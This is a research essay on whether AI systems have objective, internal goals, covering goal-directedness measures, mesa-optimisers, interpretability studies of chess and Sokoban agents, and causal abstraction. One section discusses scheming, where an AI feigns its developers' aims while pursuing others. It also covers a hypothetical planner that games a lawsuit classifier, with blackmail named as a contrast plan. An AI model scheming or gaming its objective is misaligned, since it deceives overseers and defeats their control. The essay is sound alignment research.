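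All of this assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model equally careless on both would appear weak but fully committed. A low score also may not show a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt, and a model trained to keep its answers short might be pursuing brevity instead. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

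### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

The same mouse can score near the top of one measure and near the bottom of the other. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective, and that a score describes how well a system fits the framework someone has used to model it. They support this mostly with conceptual arguments, and partly with an experiment on networks' weights.

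One objection concerns a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks just like wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the maximum, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This seems to show only that the maze is a bad place to test the mouse. The mouse may still want cheese, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it, and moving the mouse to a maze with cheese would be the way to find out. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

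Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any piece? Would buffalo cheese do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or save it? However many conditions we list, we can always ask whether the goal includes another. Experiments can settle some of these questions, as Brown and Young's did by offering agents objects in new colours and shapes, but not all of them.

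However, a goal can be indefinite in some respects and definite in others. If the mouse has never encountered any dairy product except cheese, there may be no fact about whether it wants cheese in particular or dairy products in general, but it may still be a fact that the mouse wants cheese more than it wants the corner. Many properties that we accept as real are like this. For example, a mountain has no exact edge, but it is definitely taller than the hill next to it.

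Goals are harder to measure when there are two mice. If both want the same piece of cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a bad nose. The causal diagrams behind MacDermott and colleagues' measure don't allow such circular dependence. Methods from game theory do, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for monitoring AI systems that deal with one another. It is a weaker argument against objective goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

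Their last argument is that an agent's surroundings partly determine its goal. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. In their view, the mouse is directed towards cheese, although nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow things. If so, two identical networks could have different goals because they were trained or operate in different environments, and an agent's goal would not supervene on its parameters alone.

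A realist can accept this and say that goals supervene on the agent together with its environment and history, just as the authorship of a painting depends on more than its molecules. But the two identical networks will make the same moves in the same new maze, so a difference in goals that comes only from their pasts cannot explain anything they do there. A goal specified by what the agent can detect, such as "reach something yellow", is a better candidate for a cause.

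### Relative does not mean unreal

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices made by whoever is describing it. They call these choices together a reference frame. On their account, each choice affects whether the system meets one of the four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

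For example, one could draw the boundary of a learning system around an entire neural network, or around only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. Deciding which goals are meaningful requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of that principle arbitrary.

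This does not show that goals are unreal. A passenger asleep on a train has a velocity of 0 km/h relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track. Her velocity depends on the frame, but within any given frame it has a definite value, whatever anyone's opinion. A simple rule converts velocities between frames, and observers in every frame agree about some things, such as whether two trains collide.

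Goals are partly like motion, which can only be described relative to a frame of reference. Whether a system is an agent may have no answer until someone specifies a boundary, a list of possible outcomes and a standard of success. Given those choices, its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure can be calculated. People who choose different frames must still agree about what the system does when someone moves the cheese, much as observers in different frames must agree about whether two trains collided.

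But nobody has a rule for converting a goal in one frame into a goal in another. Abel and colleagues have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame. Without one, it is hard to tell whether two people who describe an agent's goal differently disagree or are describing the same thing in different terms. Until someone works this out, the comparison with velocity shows only that a frame-dependent property can be objective, not that goals are.

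The choice of frame can be less arbitrary for goals than for velocity. Two frames moving steadily relative to each other are equally correct for measuring velocity, but some descriptions of an agent predict its behaviour far better than others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame. If we adopt it, we have a reason to prefer one description over another, although two may still predict equally well.

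### Whether a pattern can cause its own parts

If an agent's goal is a real pattern in its moves, such as a run of moves towards the cheese, the pattern does not cause the moves that make it up. It is odd to say that the pattern caused the agent to turn left, since the turn is part of the pattern. The pattern can have other effects, such as leading an observer to bet on the next move or a developer to withdraw the agent.

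A counterfactual is evidence of causation only when it connects two distinct things, so the two "would" conditions for a difference-making cause don't remove the difficulty. If the agent had not been one that goes to the cheese, it would not have gone to the cheese here, but that is nearly true by definition. Kim gave a similar example in 1973. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday, but yesterday's being Monday does not cause today to be Tuesday.

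An interpretationist can give a better answer, which is that the goal is a disposition the agent has before it makes any particular move. A disposition to go to the cheese in all sorts of mazes is distinct from turning left in this one, and an agent could have it and still fail to turn left because of a fault. This raises the exclusion argument again, because whatever in the network underlies the disposition might cause the turn, rather than the disposition itself. The replies to that argument are available here too, and they work best if the same underlying state produces the agent's behaviour in many different mazes.

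Interpretationism does not guarantee that a single internal state explains a system's behaviour. A table could list the right move for every position in a huge but finite collection of mazes. (Block used a similar table in 1981, for a machine that could hold a conversation, to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence.) In those mazes, the table would produce the same moves as an agent that works out its route from a stored target, so any measure based only on the moves would score them equally. But changing one entry in the table would alter one move, whereas changing the stored target would redirect the agent in every maze. The stored target explains why the agent's moves fit together, while the table's moves fit together because of how someone filled it in.

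## Objectives as parts of the mechanism

If the agent with a stored target has a goal and the table of moves does not, a definition of goals must refer to what happens inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) proposed an influential definition of this kind.

### Systems that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

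Training is an optimiser in the sense that it searches through parameter settings for ones that score well. If the trained network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and call the score its search uses the mesa-objective. They compare training to evolution. Plants follow heuristics that evolution selected, but people also search for ways to get what they want, and what they want can conflict with evolution's "objective", as when they decide not to have children.

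Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since it scores perfectly on "1 for doing what this bottle cap does, 0 for anything else", but that objective is uninformative. A system has a mesa-objective only if it searches through options. Having an internal state that stands for a goal and steers behaviour is not enough. A homing device that stores a location and always turns towards it has such a state, but it has no mesa-objective because it never compares options.

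Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they expect it to produce coherent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If a system computes its actions from its mesa-objective, those actions should keep serving that objective when circumstances change. They call this an assumption and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Three claims about what is inside

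"The network has an internal goal" can mean at least three things. For a maze agent that goes to the cheese, they are:

- **A separate component.** One part of the network holds the goal, and the rest works out how to achieve whatever that part specifies. Overwriting that part with "corner" would produce an equally competent corner-seeker.
- **A distributed representation.** Activations in many parts of the network carry information about a target, mixed with other information, and this guides the agent's moves. Changing the information would redirect the agent, but there may be no clean way to install an arbitrary new goal.
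- **A set of habits.** The network has learned many responses, such as turning left when there is something yellow to the left, which together usually lead to the cheese. Changing one response would leave the others as they were.

A mesa-optimiser need not have a separate component for its goal. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the term refers to a network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a "subagent" inside the network.

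### The case against goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the idea of internal goals as part of a reply to an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument, which they take from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning implies that networks should almost never generalise. Far more functions fit only the training data than also succeed on new data, yet trained networks usually generalise.

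The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested treating possibilities as equally likely only for variables that are explanatorily fundamental. If goals explain behaviour, one could count possible goals without counting possible behaviours. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism". They defend "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals just categorises patterns of behaviour, and that an AI system really learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate.

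Belrose and Pope reduce goals to behaviour, not to physical states as Kim did. A commenter on their essay objected that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to some internal mechanism. In a footnote on this point, they argue that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive. Even if goals supervene on behaviour, behaviour need not be more fundamental. A lock's setting can't change without changing which keys would open it, but the setting explains which keys work, not the other way round.

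Belrose and Pope also argue that training is unlikely to produce what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from a "goal-achieving engine". Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully separated system must keep information irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. Their claim about architecture is empirical, and it is plausible for an agent that only ever needs to find cheese. It is less plausible for a language model that must take on a new task with every prompt, because such a model needs to be ready for many goals.

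The commenter replied that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from becoming modular, since evolution shaped whole organisms, which turned out very modular. One of the essay's authors answered that modularity is too vague a concept to be useful here. Whoever is right, the argument concerns only a separate component.

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because in the frog's environment snapping at either catches the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that there is no precise fact for selection to determine. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But a goal can be vague and still be real, and considering only likely situations leaves out the cases that worry safety researchers, such as a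 maze in which the cheese has moved.

Finally, they claim that goal reductionism is more useful because it lets researchers predict a system's goals from the behaviour in its training data, whereas goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation" about hidden motives. They acknowledge that this method leaves open which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. That is a large omission, because the maze agent's training data fitted both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. The charge of unfalsifiability also seems wrong, since researchers can test claims about a network's internal states by changing those states.

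### Whether an inner objective would be irrelevant

In one argument, Belrose and Pope grant that a system might search for options that score well on an internal objective. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates N possible plans for an operation with a language model. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that "minimise the chance of a lawsuit" may be a poor description of what this system does, because its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. If N is very large, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers.

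Some invented numbers show how the two parts interact. Suppose the language model proposes an ordinary operation 90 per cent of the time, an operation with extra checks 9.9 per cent of the time, and endless cleaning 0.1 per cent of the time. The classifier rates cleaning as the least risky and the ordinary operation as the most risky. The system then chooses as follows:

| Plans proposed (N) | Ordinary operation | Extra checks | Cleaning only |
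|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The language model is the same in every row, and only the amount of selection by the classifier changes, so the inner objective does affect which plan is chosen. With 5,000 proposals, it almost completely determines the choice, and a classifier that penalised delay would lead to different plans. Belrose and Pope compare the inner objective to a Bayesian update on the language model's proposals, which also implies that it affects the outcome.

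The example supports the weaker conclusion that researchers could find an inner objective and still misdescribe it. "Avoid lawsuits" is the wrong label for a score that endless cleaning can satisfy. The commenter read the argument similarly, as a warning that an internal symbol need not correspond neatly to anything in the world. How far this generalises depends on what the score measures. Belrose and Pope say that any inner optimiser would have similar dynamics, since it would use scores from some internal classifier to select among computations. But a classifier that rates descriptions of plans by their resemblance to past cases is much easier to fool than a chess program that scores a position by whether the opponent is in checkmate.

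The hospital argument appears under the heading "Inner goals would be irrelevant", but it differs from the exclusion argument. The hospital argument is that a system's inner objective may not match its behaviour, and whether it does depends on the particular system. The exclusion argument applies even to a goal that matches the behaviour perfectly. Belrose and Pope come closer to exclusion when they define goal reductionism. They say that an AI system has no true underlying goal and "rather" has heuristics, as if having heuristics ruled out having a goal. But the heuristics might realise the goal, and a lower-level account that ruled out goals would also rule out heuristics.

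The commenter thought the overall point about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that most of the arguments were too confused to be much evidence about either. If goal reductionism can be true of one kind of system and false of another, it doesn't follow from the concept of a goal, and researchers have to look inside each system to find out whether it holds.

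The lack of a separate goal component doesn't show that a system has no real goals. As far as anyone knows, people have no removable part that holds the desire for lunch, but they still want lunch. A distributed representation could count as a difference-making cause if changing it changed the agent's choices across many situations. There would be a much stronger reason to deny that an agent has an internal goal if its choices in different situations depended on unrelated responses, with no shared state that affected them all.

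### Readable and used information

The best evidence on such shared states comes from studies of the plans and target locations that networks represent. An agent that pursues a goal by planning should represent both, though neither is itself a goal.

Researchers often look for such information with a probe. If the probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it, as the critic's estimate in CoinRun illustrates. The probe may also compute the answer itself. To check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random parameters, and see whether it does as well. To show that a network uses the information, they have to change it and see whether the output changes as expected.

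### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a hand-written search program. They left the search program out, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. They asked whether the network's first move depended on information about the follow-up.

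Researchers slightly altered the board in each chess puzzle, for example by removing a piece, in ways that greatly affected a strong network's output but hardly affected a weak one's. They then ran the strong network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's follow-up move would land reduced the log odds of the correct opening move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the opening move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to only 37 per cent.

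They also found that one attention weight, a number that controls how much information passes from one square to another, carried information from the follow-up's landing square back to the opening move's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights in the same group to zero all at once. A probe identified the follow-up's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

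The information was therefore readable, and the network used it, at least in puzzles chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so they did not show that it searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes finds the correct move and then plays another. They worked out which move it would choose if stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which the correct move appeared partway through but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Setting the same attention weight to zero again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of them.

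In 68.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one, and its later layers favoured safer play in general. When the researchers shifted the activations to put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training score doesn't explain the safer play, because when Sandmann and colleagues reran the search that had supplied the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move.

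This partly supports Belrose and Pope, since a network may not play the winning move even if it has a mechanism that computes it. But even in the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead raised the probability of the right move, though a learned preference for safety outweighed this effect.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of how it works. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A probe that saw only the activations for that square did far better than one that saw the raw board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected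 paths from boxes to targets, and in some levels the agent appeared to drop a blocked route and form a longer one. Bush and colleagues also report that they could steer the agent by altering these plans, so the agent was using them to choose its moves.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another agent with the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids of activations. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 grids. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference. Editing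 the grids for box movements made the agent switch to a different move in 86.3 per cent of attempts.

They also worked out much of how the agent builds a plan. Some parameters start short paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. This resembles a search, although it isn't obvious that the strength of an activation counts as a score on an explicitly represented objective.

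The agent's goal of putting boxes on targets appears to be spread between activations that mark where the targets are and parameters that build paths from those places, rather than held in a single component. This fits the claim of a distributed representation better than the claim of separate habits, because the same parameters build paths in every layout. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened those parameters by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. They found similar structures in four other networks they trained independently.

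The grids that mark the targets are among the 37 whose erasure did little harm. The agent may still rely on them, because the test erased only what the grids had stored from earlier steps, and the agent sees the targets again at every step.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it navigated text maps towards a goal square, to identify what was in each square. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the map than a linear probe's success would be, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the answer itself. The neural network probe's top prediction for the goal's location was, on average, less than two steps off even on 15×15 grids.

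Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. Larger versions of this probe did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probe was not simply solving the maze itself.

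The researchers then tested whether the decoded map could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an imprecise map. But across grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of its moves were right for the real grid and only 82.5 per cent for the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever guides the model.

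To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal on the map and copied activations from the run on one version into the run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even when they copied the activations for the grid itself. Copying every layer at once did change it, at least for the text describing the grid and for the point just before the answer. However, replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses the particular information the probes read. Arghal and colleagues leave that question open. The single-layer result is evidence against a goal component confined to one of the three layers they tested, but a representation spread across many layers could produce the same result.

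## Testing whether a goal-level description matches a network's causal structure

Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs to see whether one kind of information affected a language model's moves. Causal abstraction is a theory for using such experiments to test a whole description of a network. A researcher writes down a small causal model of the network's hypothesized computation, matches the model's parts to activations, and checks whether changing those activations has the effects the model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, proposed the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the search for intelligible algorithms inside networks.

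### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model, in this theory, is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. A neural network already fits this definition, with its activations as the variables. So does a goal-level description of a maze agent at a junction. It could have three variables, each with the value "left" or "right": the side the cheese is on (C), the side the agent is heading for (T) and the move (M). "The agent seeks the cheese" then becomes two rules:

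$$T:=C\qquad\qquad M:=T$$

A rival description replaces C with K, the side that leads to the corner.

Comparing the network with such a description takes two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into values for the variables of the simple model. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

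$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* on the network that ω covers. Here 𝓛 is the network and 𝓗 is the simple model. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and carries it out on the simple model. The description fits if both routes always give the same answer.

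Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a stricter version in 2019. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), it requires every state of the simple model to correspond to some state of the network, and in a "constructive" abstraction each variable of the simple model has its own group of neurons, which it shares with no other variable.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a constructive abstraction. A small network looks at two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. With the objects in the first pair coded as 0 or 1, it computes

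$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\qquad\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

If the objects in the first pair are identical, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the objects differ, one value is 1 and the other is 0, depending on the objects' order. The variable "the first pair is identical" therefore corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) both representing "different". The next layer gives h₁ and h₂ the same weights, so replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1), or the reverse, changes nothing in that layer or later ones.

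### What this adds to the debate about higher-level causes

Causal abstraction gives a precise form to Woodward's earlier proposal that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its realiser. Intervening on the goal variable T means putting the network into a state that τ maps to the new value of T. The test therefore never requires Baumgartner's impossible experiment, in which the goal changes while its realiser stays fixed.

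The other requirement is realisation-insensitivity, which means that every network state that τ translates as "heading left" must lead to the same move. Otherwise, the two routes will sometimes give different results. This is more demanding than List and Menzies's condition, which concerned only the closest alternatives to the actual realiser.

The theory leaves open whether the higher-level variable causes anything that its realiser does not, and which variables are goals. In the description above, T changes from maze to maze, but the agent's goal does not. The goal is in the rule that sets T to the side with the cheese. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that replace a rule as well as ones that fix a value, so the theory permits changing "T := C" to "T := K". Most experiments change only values, so they test the goal indirectly by checking whether the heading depends on the cheese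 or on the corner.

### An interchange intervention

Researchers usually change a value by copying activations from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention. This keeps the inserted activations within the range the network produces.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers suspect that a certain group of activations in a maze agent encodes its target. They choose 200 mazes in which the cheese and the corner both lie to the right of a junction. They run the agent in each maze, but replace the suspected activations with those from another maze, where the cheese lies to the left. The corner is also on the left in half of these other mazes and on the right in the rest.

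| Where the inserted activations came from | Agent turned left | "Cheese" predicts | "Corner" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese left, corner left (100 swaps) | 92 | Left | Left |
| Cheese left, corner right (100 swaps) | 78 | Left | Right |

If the activations encode which side the cheese is on, the agent should turn left every time. It does so in 170 of 200 cases, or 85 per cent. If they encode which side the corner is on, it should turn left in the top row and right in the bottom row. It does so in 92 + 22 = 114 cases, or 57 per cent. Each percentage is a description's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network does what that description predicts.

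All of the difference comes from the bottom row. On the top row alone, both descriptions would have scored 92 per cent, for the same reason that a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker could not be told apart in the original training mazes.

Two checks would make the result more convincing. The first is to swap in activations from other mazes with the cheese on the right, which should leave the agent turning right. If it often turned left anyway, the swap might just be disrupting it. The second is to measure how often the agent goes to the cheese without any swap. If it does so in only 90 per cent of such mazes, 85 per cent is close to the best one could expect.

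The corner model's low score shows that these activations don't simply record where the corner is. The corner may still matter, though, because the agent turned left less often when the other maze had its corner on the right (78 against 92). A third description, in which the target depends on both, might do better than either.

Strictly, a single failed swap is enough to refute a description. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, for large networks, researchers in practice aim for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the match. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can say a network has made a mistake only if we tolerate some mismatch. Suppose an agent turns away from the cheese in one odd maze. We could always write a more complicated description that fits perfectly, in which the agent wants cheese except in that maze. To say instead that the agent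 wanted the cheese and misjudged where the cheese was, we have to prefer the simpler description, even though it is less accurate.

### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely represent a variable in its own group of neurons. Suppose the sum of two activations, *a* and *b*, encodes which side the cheese is on, and their difference, *a* − *b*, encodes something unrelated. In the run researchers want to alter, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so the sum is 4 and the difference is −2. In the other run, *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, so the sum is 10. Copying only *a* from the other run would change both the sum and the difference. To copy only the sum, researchers would set *a* = 4 and *b* = 6, which makes the sum 10 and keeps the difference at −2.

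Replacing *a* and *b* with their sum and difference rotates the axes used to describe them (apart from a change of scale). A method called distributed alignment search optimizes the rotation so that the network's outputs after each swap match those of the simple model as closely as possible. Geiger and co-authors reported in 2024 that a network trained to compare pairs of objects implemented the obvious algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. They found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the first two comparisons, but they could identify both comparisons after rotating a layer's activations.

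Once researchers allow rotations, they have to decide what else to allow.

### When any map is allowed

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The result covers the swaps that researchers use in practice, and it needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital pictures do.
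2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its steps are in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a map can recover the input from the activations and compute the value each variable in the algorithm would have. The third means that some activations will produce any output the algorithm calls for after a swap. If both hold, a sufficiently complicated map can make the network follow the algorithm, whatever the network was doing before. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

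Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained a reversible neural network as the map to align algorithms with several models. When the task was comparing pairs, rotations had worked well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third. The more powerful map achieved nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, and its accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random parameters.

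The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task about names. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which represents the order in which the names appear. With the powerful map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. Before a model has learned the task, the map must be supplying most of the computation that the researchers would attribute to the model.

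The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. One algorithm for comparing pairs starts by copying the first object, and even the powerful map matched this algorithm only about half the time. Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have succeeded.

The theorem is most troubling for goals when the cheese is always in the corner of the maze. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are then both correct algorithms for the task, so an unrestricted map could fit either one to any agent that does well and meets the other assumptions. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent's moves rule out one of the two.

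But some descriptions predict the same moves in every maze. An agent that always goes to the cheese can also be described as heading for the corner unless the cheese is on the other side. This second description uses K and a new variable E, for whether the cheese and the corner are on the same side. Given K, E can be worked out from C and C from E. If a map may recombine variables freely, it can therefore make any network that fits one description fit the other. Geiger and colleagues show the same thing with two circuits for comparing pairs, one of which computes the final answer from all four objects at once and never compares the second pair by itself.

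### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map can still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This function can be built from simpler ones in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for a computer to check every candidate. The researchers only assigned variables to groups of neurons, without using rotations or more complex maps.

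One study tested two algorithms and found that both passed every interchange intervention. Together, they could be mapped perfectly onto the network in 159 ways. The researchers also worked in the other direction, deleting parts of the network and keeping whatever still computed the function. This gave 85 working subnetworks, each of which could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

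When Méloux and colleagues repeated this with other small networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect location for one algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to about 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off at four functions. This gives some reason to expect fewer rival explanations in networks that have to use their neurons for many purposes. The researchers accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why. They also partially checked a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

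Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Disagreement about location is less serious for a realist about goals, because a network could store a single target in two places. Two different algorithms that pass the same tests are harder for a realist to accept, since it seems that the network can actually be running at most one of them.

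Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This works well for descriptions at different levels, such as "seeking cheese" and "adding up activations". It does less to resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Méloux and colleagues present it as reasonable to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, but a researcher who does this can no longer claim that the explanation is the true one.

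### Which maps to allow

The most common proposed restriction on the map is that it must be linear, as a rotation is. The main argument for this is that each layer begins by multiplying activations by parameters and adding the results, so the next layer can easily use information stored linearly. Requiring linearity would also usually distinguish the two descriptions of the cheese-seeker above, because E is not a linear function of C and K.

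However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and networks also contain non-linear steps. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's size, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. Linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves, since in Sutter and colleagues' experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Linearity is therefore a hypothesis about how a given network stores information, and it needs its own evidence, which is difficult to collect with methods that assume it.

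Another proposal is to prefer simple maps. Researchers who use probes have argued for years about how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated probe. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled, and they call the same problem for causal abstraction the non-linear representation dilemma. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity did not pick out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and that it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. It also isn't clear what should be simple, since a complicated map can make a very simple goal fit. One answer, in the spirit of Dennett's test for real patterns, would be to add up the lengths of the goal-level description, the map and the list of exceptions. This would penalize the elaborate maps in the theorem, though the total would still depend on the language they are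 all written in.

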